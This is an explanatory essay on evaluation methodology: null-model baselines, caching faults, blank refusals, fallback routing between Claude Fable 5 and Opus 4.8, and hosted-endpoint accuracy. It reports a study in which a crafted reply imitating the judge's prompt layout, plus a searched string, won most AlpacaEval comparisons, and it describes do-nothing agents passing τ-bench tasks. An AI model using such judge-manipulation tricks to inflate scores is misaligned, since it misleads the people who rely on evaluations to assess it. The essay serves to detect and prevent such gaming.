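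A model that gives the same reply to every question does badly on some evaluations. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested such "null models" on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a reference model. Ordinary constant replies, such as "Pick me!" or a few sentences of self-praise, won less than 1% of the comparisons.

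The researchers then wrote a reply that imitated the layout of the judge's instructions, with a fake question and two empty answers. Its win rate was 76.8%, which rose to 86.5% when they added a string of characters found by random search. The best verified model at the time had a win rate of 57.5%. All three win rates are corrected for answer length. Nobody would leave such a reply in a stub by accident, so the high scores are evidence about cheating. The result below 1% is the relevant one for forgotten settings, since a score that low would make most evaluators look for a fault.

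An agent that does nothing can score well on some tests of agents. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, examined ten such tests, including τ-bench, where the agent handles customers' requests to an airline or a shop. An agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%. Some tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that the rules don't allow to be changed, and the scorer marks them as passed if the booking database is unchanged at the end, which it always is when the agent does nothing. In the shop half of the test, 6% of the tasks had this flaw.

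WebArena tests agents on tasks they carry out on websites. Zhu and colleagues found that the model acting as judge accepted an empty reply when the correct answer was "N/A".

These flaws persisted after the study that described them. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that an empty run still passes 5 of the 115 shop tasks in τ-bench, or 4.3%. In a case from *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026), an agent that was supposed to summarise a chapter read the file and then stopped. The harness's check marked the empty submission as invalid, but the harness then gave it a perfect score.

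Newer tests can avoid this problem. *MultiVerse* (2026) tested an agent that gave one fixed, uninformative reply and used no tools. The agent passed 0 of 397 tasks. By the rule of thumb from the previous section, its true success rate is below about 0.8% (3/397). A score of 5% on *MultiVerse* would therefore rule out a do-nothing stub, but a score of 38% on the airline half of τ-bench would not.

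Evaluators should run a null model first and report its score next to the real one. If the two scores are close, the result gives no evidence that a working model was connected. One null model isn't enough, because different tests give high scores to different fixed replies. A reasonable set is an empty reply, a polite refusal, a fixed harmless sentence and, for multiple-choice questions, the same letter every time. Refusal tests also need some harmless requests that a working model should answer, or a model that always refuses will score close to 100%.

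Keeping the null model's result for each task also helps. A real agent that scores 38% on the airline tasks will almost certainly pass some that the null model fails. If a new run passes exactly the tasks that the null model passed, a stub or a dead connection probably produced it.

Testing a run that should pass also matters, because a broken scorer that fails everything would also give the null model zero. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* reports a version of both controls that required no model calls. τ-bench's scorer gave a recorded successful run a score of 1, and gave the same run 0 when one database entry was corrupted.

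### Answers stored from an earlier checkpoint

A harness that caches answers combines the details that identify a request into one string and hashes it to get a *key*. If the key is already in the cache, the harness returns the stored answer without calling the model. If the key omits a detail that affects the answer, the harness can return an answer that was stored for a different request.

None of four popular harnesses is documented as including a hash of the weights in its cache key. According to UK AISI, Inspect's key contains only the name, address, prompt and settings already mentioned, the available tools and the repetition number. lmms-eval's *Response Cache* describes a "model_hash", but the harness computes it from the model's name and arguments. Hugging Face's *Lighteval documentation* says that a new cache is created when the weights change, for example with a new revision. However,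 the cache's folder depends on the model's name and a hash of its configuration, and neither necessarily changes when someone overwrites the files in a local folder.

The caching code in lm-eval leaves the model out of the cache key, hashing only the request's type and contents. The evaluator chooses the database file, and anyone who uses one file for two models gets the first model's answers for both.

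Suppose the key is

SHA-256("./checkpoints/latest", question, settings).

On Monday, the evaluators test a checkpoint on 1,000 questions and it scores 60%. On Wednesday, the training job writes a better checkpoint, which would score 70%, to the same folder. The evaluators run the test again. All 1,000 keys match, so the run reuses Monday's answers, finishes in seconds and scores exactly 60% again. The evaluators wrongly conclude that two days of training didn't improve the model.

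A partly filled cache is harder to spot than a full one, which produces the fairly obvious symptoms of an identical score and an impossibly fast run. If the evaluators add 250 new questions of the same difficulty on Wednesday, the new checkpoint answers only those, and the expected score is (1,000 × 60% + 250 × 70%) / 1,250 = 62%. They would see a believable improvement of 2 points when the real one was 10.

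To test for stored answers, evaluators change the cache key, rerun a sample of questions and compare the new answers with the old ones. In Inspect, they can change the key by adding a label, which UK AISI calls a scope. With other harnesses, they can point the cache at an empty folder. They should compare the full text, because two checkpoints may give the same correct answer in different words. If the checkpoints word at least 10% of their answers differently, the chance that a random sample of 50 shows no difference is at most 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

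Stored answers can differ from new ones even when the cache is sound, for the same numerical reasons that log-probabilities vary, and answers sampled at random will differ every time. The evaluators should therefore run the sample twice without the cache. If the stored answers differ from the new ones much more often than the two new runs differ from each other, another model or configuration produced the stored answers.

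The best prevention is to include a hash of the weights in the cache key, which Inspect allows through the cache's scope. For a final, published run, it is simpler to switch the cache off and pay for every answer. The prompt caching that providers such as Anthropic offer can stay on, because it reuses the processing of the prompt and the model still writes a new answer.

### Blank replies that receive a score

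The scorer may receive an empty reply even when the right model is connected, with the right weights and an empty cache. Evaluators run into this when they use their own harness with a provider's model. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, when a safety classifier on a recent Claude model declines a request, the server returns HTTP status 200, the code for success, with an empty list in place of the answer. A separate field gives "refusal" as the reason for stopping. The reply still includes the requested model's name, so checking that name would not reveal that the model wrote nothing.

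A classifier may also cut off an answer partway through. Anthropic advises users to discard the partial text, but a harness that doesn't check why the answer stopped would score it as a complete answer.

UK AISI's *Fallbacks* warns that Inspect treats a refusal like any other output by default, and that the resulting score of zero is indistinguishable from real failure. If the evaluator switches on an option called *fail_on_refusal*, Inspect raises an error that includes the category of the refusal. (Inspect can also have another model retry the request, which makes it necessary to log who answered.)

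With this option on, the first refusal stops the whole evaluation unless the evaluator also tells Inspect to continue after errors. The option also applies to grader models unless they have their own setting. Some agent programs catch every error during a request, and one that runs in the same process as Inspect can hide the refusal again.

Few harnesses make the problem visible in the published result. Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026), in *Rollout Cards*, audited 50 popular repositories for training and evaluating models and found none that reported the number of failed or skipped runs beside the score. They counted 11 cases in which the code silently included failures in the score, 31 in which it dropped them without a visible count, and 9 in which it logged them somewhere else. (One repository appears under two headings.)

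The effect of an empty reply on the score depends on the test. Suppose a classifier blocks 60 of 200 hacking tasks and the model solves 84 of the other 140. In a refusal test, the classifier also blocks 60 of 200 harmful requests, and the model complies with 28 of the other 140.

| Test | Blanks scored like answers | Blanks left out |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tasks solved | 84 of 200, or 42% | 84 of 140, or 60% |
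| Harmful requests answered | 28 of 200, or 14% | 28 of 140, or 20% |

The harness scores an empty reply as "incapable" in the first test and as "safe" in the second, and both errors make the model look less dangerous. If the connection were dead, the model would score 0% on both tests, as would a perfectly safe model with no hacking ability.

Leaving the blanks out doesn't fully solve the problem, because the remaining 140 are not a random sample. The evaluators should publish the number of requests that came back blank, the score with the blanks included and the score without them.

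Before scoring, evaluators should also sort empty replies by cause. If the model refused, they need to decide what the test is meant to measure. If it reached the length limit, they need to raise the limit and run the item again. If there was a network error, they only need to retry. If the model stopped normally without writing anything, the empty reply is its real answer and should be scored. Evaluators should also keep failed replies out of the cache, or the retry will return the same empty reply. lmms-eval, for example, does not store empty answers.

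### A truncated answer on the Open LLM Leaderboard

Answers that end too early cause the same confusion as blanks, and they are harder to notice because there is some text to score. Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked openly available models by running them through one harness, published a score of 5.99 for a small fine-tuned Llama 2 model on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. The user zhentaocc reported in *Cannot reproduce accuracy of mncai/Llama2-7B-guanaco-dolphin-500 gsm8k* that the same model scored 13.12 with the same version of the harness.

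A maintainer of the leaderboard asked for the user's individual answers and compared them with the leaderboard's stored answers, which had stopped too early, at a full stop followed by a new line. A model usually works through a GSM8K problem in several sentences before giving the result, so an early stop can remove the result from a correct solution.

The maintainer recognised the bug. The team had accidentally run a test version of its software in production. After discovering the mistake, it had rerun 150 models the previous December but missed this one. A new run gave 12.74. The maintainer attributed the remaining 0.38-point gap to hardware differences.

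The fault here was in the harness. The leaderboard had loaded the intended weights, so comparing hashes or log-probabilities would have found nothing. Checking how the answers ended would have exposed the fault, because a large share of them broke off after a sentence or two. Evaluators can do this in a few minutes by reading 20 raw answers in full and plotting the lengths of the rest.

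## Logging which model answered each request

Evaluators who test a model through its developer's own service depend on the information returned with each answer, because they can't hash the weights or inspect the servers. That information normally includes the name of the model that produced the answer, which can differ from the name in the request even when the request went to the official address.

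### Aliases, routers and load balancers

An *alias* is a model name that the provider can point to a new version at any time, like gpt-5.5 in the earlier caching example. Providers also offer dated names, which evaluators choose because they expect them to stay fixed. They usually do, but in May 2025 Google released a new preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro and redirected the dated name of the March preview, gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25, to the new model. Google announced the change as an improvement that required no action from developers. Anyone halfway through an evaluation using the March name would have finished it on a different model without changing a setting.

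A *router* chooses a model for each prompt. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, a router decided whether a fast model or a slower reasoning model would answer. The router failed for part of the first day, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that GPT-5 had seemed "way dumber" as a result. Developers whose programs sent requests through the API picked the model themselves, so among people testing GPT-5, the fault mainly affected those who typed their questions into ChatGPT.

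A *load balancer* spreads requests over many servers that are supposed to be interchangeable. In September 2025, Anthropic explained that, starting on 5 August, it had sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer prompts. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August raised the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users got many bad answers and others got none. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one request sent to the wrong servers.

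Comparing model names would not have caught this fault, since the requests apparently still reached Sonnet 4 in another configuration. But evaluators who had logged the time of each request could later identify which results came from the affected weeks.

### How Claude Fable 5 hands a request to another model

Safety fallbacks are easier to trace because the provider intends and records them. The best-documented case is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), misuse of the model's hacking skills could do serious damage, so Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model, answers queries on some topics in its place. Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, released to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems.

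Classifiers check every request to Fable 5. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains that at launch the classifiers blocked three kinds of request: offensive hacking, biology and the life sciences, and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. Anthropic tuned them to miss as little as possible, and they sometimes block harmless technical work.

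When a request sent through the API is flagged, the API returns the empty refusal described in the previous section unless the request includes a setting called *fallbacks*. With that setting, the API runs the same request on Opus 4.8 and returns a single response. Anthropic's own applications, including Claude Code, switch models automatically. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* adds that Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log event and not in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had answered.

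An API response that came from the fallback differs from an ordinary one in three places:

- The *model* field contains the name of the model that produced the returned message, here Opus 4.8.
- A *fallback block* in the content marks the point of the handover and gives the names of both models.
- A list called *usage.iterations* has one entry for each attempt. The attempt that Fable 5 declined appears as an ordinary "message", and the attempt by Opus 4.8 as a "fallback_message".

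If Opus 4.8 also declines, the list still contains a "fallback_message" entry, even though neither model answered. The detection function that Bricken and colleagues published in June checks only for that entry, so it would count a double refusal as an answer from Opus 4.8. Anthropic's current example code also checks that the stop reason, the field that records why the response ended, isn't "refusal".

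The evaluator's settings also affect which model answers. If *fallbacks* is set to "default", Anthropic picks the second model based on the category of the flagged request, and it can change that choice later. Evaluators who accept fallbacks should name the second model themselves. They can give it its own answer length and reasoning settings, which should also be logged. If the second model is overloaded or the evaluator has reached its rate limit, the API returns the refusal, so a harness that sends too many requests at once can get blanks in place of some answers.

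The setting also can't be turned on for a whole account or session, so every request has to include it. Bricken and colleagues warn that the code for retries and for continuing after a tool call often builds its own requests and leaves the setting out. An evaluation with that bug would get answers from Opus 4.8 for some flagged requests and no answer for others.

The log can only show a substitution that the provider discloses. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Anthropic's original plan to make Fable 5 less effective, without telling the user, at requests about developing frontier language models. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. It then reversed the decision and let such requests fall back visibly to Opus 4.8. That share is negligible for most tests, but a test of how well AI can do AI research consists largely of the targeted requests.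 Under the original plan, the log for such a test would still have listed "claude-fable-5" on every line.

### Conversations that stay with the fallback

Once a conversation has fallen back, Anthropic sends its later requests directly to the fallback model, provided they still carry the *fallbacks* setting. This *sticky routing*, as Anthropic calls it, is meant to avoid paying for an attempt by Fable 5 that the classifiers would almost certainly stop again. Anthropic keeps the routing decision for about an hour.

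No model declines anything on these later turns, so their responses have no fallback block. Here are three consecutive requests from one agent task in which the classifiers flag the sixth:

| Request | Name requested | Name in the model field | Fallback block | Attempts in usage.iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | claude-fable-5 | claude-fable-5 | No | No fallback attempt |
| 6 | claude-fable-5 | claude-opus-4-8 | Yes | Fable 5, then Opus 4.8 |
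| 7 | claude-fable-5 | claude-opus-4-8 | No | Opus 4.8 only |

Suppose the task takes 20 requests and finishes within the hour. Opus 4.8 answers requests 6 to 20, or 75% of them. A script that searches each response for the fallback block finds it in only one, or 5%. The evaluators would conclude that Fable 5 had answered nearly all the requests when it had answered a quarter. The model field and *usage.iterations* both give the correct count of 15 for Opus 4.8.

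Anthropic describes sticky routing as best-effort, so Fable 5 may handle a later turn at any time, and one task can switch back and forth between models. The routing decision also applies across the customer's whole organisation, and Anthropic recognises a conversation by a hash of its opening text. If evaluators run each item several times to reduce noise, as many do, a repeat within the hour might match the earlier conversation and go straight to Opus 4.8, even if a colleague ran the first attempt. Checking the served model name on every request would detect this.

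For tasks with several agents, the log also needs a column identifying the agent that made each request. When the classifiers decline a request from one agent, only that agent moves to Opus 4.8, and the others stay on Fable 5. A main agent on Fable 5 may then build on work that a sub-agent did on Opus 4.8, and a log that covers only the main agent would not show the switch.

### Streamed answers

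Many harnesses *stream* answers, so the server sends the text in pieces as the model writes it. The first event, *message_start*, already contains a model name, but the harness should also check the rest of the stream instead of logging only that name.

Logging the model name from the first event works if the classifiers decline the request before any output, because that event then contains the fallback's name. It works on sticky turns for the same reason. If the classifiers interrupt an answer partway through, the first event has already been sent with Fable 5's name, and Opus 4.8 continues from the partial text. The log would then list only Fable 5, even though Opus 4.8 finished the answer.

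Evaluators should take the name of the model that answered from the end of the stream, where the final usage record lists every attempt. This also protects them from format changes. In June, Bricken and colleagues reported that no event in the stream marked an early decline. In Anthropic's current documentation, such a response begins with a fallback block. The final usage record was the right place to look in both versions.

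Without streaming, the API discards the partial text and Opus 4.8 starts again from the prompt. The same flagged test item can therefore produce an answer written partly by each model with streaming, and one written entirely by Opus 4.8 without it. Evaluators should use a single mode for the whole run and record which one they used.

### What the handovers did to Fable 5's scores

Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 before its launch with the fallback switched on. It recorded fallbacks in about 8% of tasks across the ten tests of its Intelligence Index, mostly on science questions, and published a combined score of 64.9, the highest of any model. Anthropic had announced that the safeguards would trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. The 8% and 5% figures are compatible because the first covers test tasks and the second covers ordinary customers' sessions, where difficult biology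 questions are presumably rarer.

We can estimate how much blending changed the result on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions from many fields. Fable 5 with its fallback scored 53%, and Opus 4.8 answered 9% of the questions. Fable 5's score on the questions it answered itself was therefore between (53 − 9) / 0.91 = 48.4%, if Opus 4.8 got all of its questions right, and 53 / 0.91 = 58.2%, if it got none right. Opus 4.8 scores a little under 46% on the whole test. If it did about as well on the diverted questions, Fable 5 scored about 53.7% on the rest, and blending lowered its result by less than a point. But the true value could be several points higher or lower, and only a separate score for each group of questions would show what it is.

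Agents' Last Exam has such scores. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 in Claude Code passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone. On tasks diverted to Opus 4.8, the pass rate was 17.6%, and the composite was 22.0%. These three numbers are enough to calculate the share of diverted tasks, d:

22.8(1 − d) + 17.6d = 22.0, so d = 0.8 / 5.2, or about 15%.

Rounding could put this anywhere between 14% and 17%, but the evaluators reported that Fable 5 had refused about 35% of the tasks. A diverted share of 35% would have produced a composite of 21.0%.

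*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the test, confirms the composite but doesn't directly resolve the conflict. It lists Claude Code with Fable 5 at 22.0% on a public set of 152 tasks and names no other model in that row. The paper marks models that relied on a second model to read the screen, but it doesn't mark Fable 5 for its fallback.

The two shares can be checked against the number of tasks. If 51 of the 152 tasks were diverted, or 34%, then 9 passes among them give 17.6%, and 23 passes among the other 101 give 22.8%. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* compares Fable 5's 22.8% with GPT-5.5's 23.8%, which also fits, as 24 passes out of 101. A diverted share of 14% to 17% would mean 21 to 25 tasks, and no whole number of passes out of 21 to 25 tasks gives 17.6%.

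The figure of about 35% is probably right, but the composite score doesn't match the other two. Adding the groups gives 32 of 152, or 21.1%, while the published composite is 22.0%. The composite may be an average over repeated runs, and the group scores may come from a single run. In the same row, Sun and colleagues report a pass rate of 20.9% on 55 tasks, which is about 11.5 tasks and so can't come from a single run. These inferences are based on rounded percentages, and a published list of the diverted tasks would make them unnecessary.

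The drop from 22.8% on 101 tasks to 17.6% on the 51 diverted tasks doesn't show how much getting Opus 4.8 in place of Fable 5 lowered the score. The standard error of the difference is about 6.8 points, which is larger than the difference itself. The diverted tasks were also different, mostly scientific ones, which may have been harder or easier for any model. It would still be reasonable to expect some loss, since Opus 4.8 passed only 15.8% of the full set when it ran in Claude Code by itself.

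The June scores now matter mainly as an example of this problem, because Snorkel AI, which helps fund the test, already lists a newer version with 122 tasks.

### Should a leaderboard rank models or services?

The blended scores raised the question of whether a leaderboard should rank models or services. The case for ranking services is that customers get the same handovers as the evaluators did. Only a small group can use Fable 5 without its classifiers, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems* argues that a score taken without them describes a version the public can't use. Artificial Analysis also disclosed in its announcement that the tested configuration had Opus 4.8 as its fallback.

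The argument for ranking models is that a leaderboard entry should reflect what the named model can do. A blended score gives Fable 5 credit for another model's answers. In the extreme case, a developer could put a new name on a weak model, send every difficult question to a strong one, and take first place. The distinction also matters for safety. Mythos 5 runs on the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, so a score in which Opus 4.8 answered the dangerous questions is little help in estimating what Mythos 5's users could do, or what a thief could do with the weights.

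A service can also change while its name stays the same. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 for a time and re-released it in July 2026 with additional safeguards. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back* compares the two releases on APEX-SWE, a software engineering test. The pass rate fell from 61.3% to 59.3% on building integrations and from 69.7% to 50.3% on diagnosing faults from a running system's data. The overall score dropped by about 10 points to 54.8%, still the highest on the leaderboard. Scores were almost the same on Mercor's other test, which covers general office work for agents (43.6% against 43.3%).

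Mercor attributes the loss to the added safeguards. A log of served model names and stop reasons would show how much of the loss came from handovers and refusals, and whether any remainder might point to a change in the model itself. Both releases have the same name, so the log should also include the date.

The blended score is more useful to buyers, while people assessing dangerous capabilities need a score for the model alone. Vals AI, which runs tests of professional work, published two sets of scores for Fable 5. The mistake is to use one kind of score for the other's purpose, which is easy when an entry gives only the model's name. Later listings are clearer. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists Fable 5 on the Intelligence Index as "with fallback" at 60 points, one behind Claude Opus 5. By then the index had nine tests instead of ten, so the change from 64.9 doesn't mean that Fable 5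 had become worse. A one-point gap between two services that divert different kinds of questions is also weak evidence about which underlying model is better.

### A log entry for every request and a rule that stops the run

Evaluators can prevent most of these problems by writing one log entry for each request before the scorer sees the answer. Each entry needs:

- the time, the test item and the agent that sent the request;
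- the requested name, copied from the request as the harness actually sent it, since a client library or an environment variable may have changed the setting;
- the served name, from the response's model field or, with streaming, from the final usage record;
- the stop reason;
- the request ID, which lets the provider find the request in its own records;
- the full list of attempts, if the provider returns one.

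Before the run, the evaluators send a test request and look at the model name in the response. Some providers resolve an alias and return the full, dated name, so a harness that required the returned name to match the requested one would stop at the first request even if the right model had answered. The evaluators therefore check that the dated name is the version they mean to test and add it to a list of permitted names. During the run, the harness stops if a response has no model name or has one that isn't on the list. If the provider returns resolved names, the harness will also stop at the first affected request when an alias moves to a new version mid-run.

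The requested name also has to match the evaluators' written plan. In Gajvoronski's comparison, described at the start, the configuration specified Claude Opus 4 when the plan was to test Opus 4.6. The provider would have served the model the harness requested, so comparing only the requested and served names would not have revealed the error.

The list of permitted model names depends on what the result will describe. If it will describe Fable 5's weights, the evaluators leave the fallback off and permit only Fable 5. Flagged requests then come back as refusals, identifiable by their stop reason, and any other model name is a real fault. If the result will describe the service, they turn the fallback on, permit Opus 4.8 as well, and count how often it answers. Permitting only Fable 5 with the fallback on would be impractical because fallbacks would keep stopping the run. If each single-request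 item independently has an 8% chance of falling back, the chance of completing 50 of them without a stop is 0.92⁵⁰, or 1.5%.

When the run stops, the evaluators should keep the response and find the cause before they continue. Resending the request until the right model answers can bias the score. The classifiers don't always decide the same way on a borderline prompt, particularly when they also judge the model's output, and the answers they eventually allow will tend to be milder.

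### How Inspect records the served model

Inspect does most of this logging automatically. According to UK AISI, the field *ModelOutput.model* holds the name of the model that produced each response. If a fallback answered, *ModelOutput.fallback* records the requested model, the model that served the request and Anthropic's list of attempts. Inspect records sticky turns in the same way, but with an empty chain of handovers, so the count includes them.

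Inspect then adds up the fallbacks for each test item, including those on requests from sub-agents and the grader. To find the affected items, the evaluator can load the log as a table and keep the rows where *fallbacks* is above zero, or filter for them in the log viewer. If Fable 5 is both the tested model and the grader, a counted fallback may have changed only the grading, so the evaluator has to check the individual requests.

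Inspect doesn't stop the run when a fallback answers. The *fail_on_refusal* option, introduced in the previous section, raises an error only if the final response is a refusal, so it doesn't raise one when Opus 4.8 answers successfully. To test Fable 5 alone, the evaluator can leave *fallback_models* unset and turn on *fail_on_refusal*, so that a flagged request raises an error. The *fallbacks* column covers only Anthropic's fallback mechanism, so the evaluator needs a few lines of their own code to catch a repointed alias by comparing *ModelOutput.model* with the list of permitted names.

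The same Inspect settings can also produce different results on different platforms. Inspect applies *fallback_models* only on Anthropic's own API. It ignores the setting and issues a warning on Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex and Microsoft's Azure, and in batch mode. If an evaluator moved a run to Bedrock, the items that Opus 4.8 had answered before would come back as refusals, and the same model would get a lower score.

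Raw responses are also worth keeping. UK AISI describes the category of a declined request, such as "cyber" or "bio", as unavailable once a fallback has answered it. Anthropic's current documentation, however, includes the category in the fallback block. Evaluators who keep the block can see on which subjects Opus 4.8 answered in place of Fable 5, and so which parts of the score don't measure Fable 5.

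## Choosing between self-hosting, a hosting company and a reseller

The server's operator can put any name in the *model* field, so a log of served names is only as trustworthy as the operator. How much more evaluators can check depends on how they access the model.

| Route | What evaluators can check | What they have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Own hardware, with open weights | File hashes, weights in memory, precision, every setting | Their own set-up |
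| The developer's endpoint | Returned names, stop reasons, agreement with published scores | The developer's account of what it runs |
| A company hosting open weights | The same, plus agreement with a copy of the weights run elsewhere | The host's weights, precision and limits |
| A gateway that discloses its routes | The same, plus which host answered | The host, and the gateway's handling of the request |
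| A reseller that doesn't disclose its routes | The answers, if they have official ones for comparison | Everything else |

### Running the weights yourself

CAISI self-hosted GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights, ran them on its own cloud servers and sent nothing to Z.ai's endpoint or to other hosts. CAISI warns that tests through those endpoints could give different results, especially for security and safeguards. It added no filters of its own, so its refusal rates describe the weights as a user would run them, not Z.ai's service. It also had to choose a precision, and picked the 8-bit version because Z.ai seemed to serve it to customers.

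Controlling the machine doesn't guarantee a correct set-up. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's first attempt to run Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on vLLM. The problem was with *tool calls*, the messages a model produces to make another program do something, which must follow that program's format. The engineer's copy was "broken", while Moonshot's own endpoint made 1,286 tool calls in 4,000 test requests with no formatting errors.

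To catch such faults, CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published scores on GPQA Diamond and on AIME 2026, a mathematics exam. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, another open-weight model, CAISI reports reproducing only the GPQA Diamond score. GPQA Diamond is multiple-choice, so this check would not have exposed a fault in tool calls, even though CAISI also ran several agent tests. Reproducing one published score for each kind of ability in the evaluation would be safer.

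Self-hosting is also expensive, and it is impossible until the developer releases the weights. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3's hacking skills in July 2026, Moonshot had launched the model but not yet published the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* attributes the small selection of tests to "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup". The overall estimate of the model's hacking ability is based on one benchmark with 41 tasks and has a wider confidence interval than the estimates for the other models.

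### Private tests and other companies' servers

The developer's endpoint is the host most likely to run an open model as intended, which makes it a natural choice for an evaluator without the hardware to self-host. Epoch AI suggests it as a reference but points out that its data security is often weaker than what other companies offer. This gives evaluators a reason to avoid it for private tests, whose questions must not leak into training data. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists finding a provider with "stable, correct inference" that keeps no data among the first steps in testing an open model.

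Bad hosting may have affected a widely discussed comparison of open and closed models. *How far behind are open models*, a study by the team behind the private benchmark WeirdML, estimates that open models trail closed ones by 8 to 10 months on private tests but only 4 to 6 on public ones. The WeirdML team, METR and Epoch AI all use third-party hosts for their private tests. The study says that hosts which serve open models badly could inflate the lag on these tests, but doesn't estimate by how much. Its other explanation for the difference is that developers train on public tests or tune their models to them. CAISI also put DeepSeek V4 Pro about 8 months behind, using weights it served itself, so bad hosting is unlikely to account for the whole lag.

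### The Endpoint Accuracy Index

Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) measures how much accuracy models lose when hosting companies serve them. Artificial Analysis tested 103 endpoints serving six open models between 8 October and 4 November 2026. It compared each endpoint with a *reference deployment*, a copy of the model that it ran itself with the developer's official weights at the recommended precision. Twenty-four endpoints scored below the reference by a statistically significant margin.

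Every endpoint took three tests:

- BFCL-500 has 500 tasks that require tool calls, and each endpoint ran it 3 times.
- HLE-250 has 250 of the harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, run 10 times.
- AA-LCR-25 has 25 questions about sets of documents some 100,000 tokens long, run 25 times.

If an endpoint's average scores are b, h and l, and the reference's are b₀, h₀ and l₀, the index is

I = (100/3) × (b/b₀ + h/h₀ + l/l₀).

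An endpoint that matches the reference on everything scores 100. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* describes the 95% interval around an endpoint's score. For one test, the half-width is t·s/√n, where s is the standard deviation across the n runs and t comes from Student's t-distribution. The interval is wider with few runs partly because t is larger (4.30 for 3 runs and 2.06 for 25). To combine the three tests, Artificial Analysis adds the squares of their half-widths and takes the square root. With equal weights, the half-width for the index is a third of that root. The interval also includes the reference's uncertainty. An endpoint counts as below the reference only if its entire interval is below 100.

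| Model | Endpoints | Below the reference | Range of the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 22 | 0 | 97.5 to 101.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 26 | 10 | 67.2 to 99.3 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 22 | 5 | 78.6 to 104.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 16 | 5 | 78.2 to 104.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 12 | 2 | 91.0 to 101.5 |
| Muse Spark Open | 5 | 2 | 93.4 to 99.9 |

Chance can't explain most of the 24 endpoints that fell below the interval. If all 103 endpoints were as good as the reference, about 2.5% of them, or two or three, would fall below it by luck. However, the interval extends 4.3 points to either side on average, so an endpoint that had lost 3% of the model's accuracy would usually pass.

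An error in the reference can also shift the scores of every endpoint for that model. None of the 26 GLM-5.3 endpoints reached 100, although 16 were statistically in line with the reference. Either every host loses a little accuracy on this model or the reference scored slightly high by chance. Artificial Analysis publishes the hardware, software and main launch settings of each reference so that others can repeat the run. It also gives the revision of the weights for three of the six models, but for GLM-5.3, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K3 it names only the repository, whose files the owner could replace.

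### The right weights, badly served

The lowest scores came from limits on output length. On HLE-250, the GLM-5.3 reference scored 63.6%, an average of 159 questions out of 250. One endpoint cut off all output, including the reasoning before the answer, at 16,384 tokens and scored 7.6%, or 19 questions. Another capped output at 32,000 tokens and scored 24.8%, or 62 questions. If the first endpoint was otherwise identical to the reference, GLM-5.3 uses more than 16,384 tokens on about 88% of the questions it can solve (140 of 159).

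The index hides much of this because it averages three tests. A score of 7.6% is 11.9% of the reference's score, so an endpoint that matched the reference on the other two tests would still get (11.9 + 100 + 100)/3, or 70.6. Evaluators should look at the score for the kind of test they plan to run.

Someone who saw only the 7.6% might reasonably suspect that a much smaller model had answered. Checking the stop reasons would mostly resolve this, because a weak model usually finishes its wrong answers instead of running into the limit as a capped model does. Stop reasons alone don't show why answers reached the limit, though. On a third GLM-5.3 endpoint, which scored 19.6%, most answers reached it because the model had started repeating itself.

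Endpoints that reason less are harder to spot. Two endpoints for GLM-5.3 Flash, a sibling model, produced about 30% fewer reasoning tokens than the reference at the same requested settings. They scored 48.4% and 48.6% on HLE-250, compared with 55.4% for the reference, even though nothing was cut off. The host could have ignored the reasoning-effort setting or served a different model. Evaluators will notice this problem only if they compare token counts with a reference.

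An endpoint can mishandle tool calls and still perform normally on other tests. Two of the five endpoints for Muse Spark Open returned booking IDs and similar arguments as numbers where the tool expected text. These two endpoints scored about 50% on BFCL-500, compared with 59.1% for the reference, but stayed within 2 points of it on the other tests. Artificial Analysis had to patch the software that interprets tool calls before it could run its own copy of this model.

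The fourth cause was that some hosts end a request after a fixed period, or close the stream before the model has finished, which removes the answers with the longest reasoning. Artificial Analysis also reports lower scores on HLE-250 and AA-LCR-25 from one endpoint where it observed no cut-off answers or drop in reasoning. Either altered weights or an undiscovered bug could explain that result.

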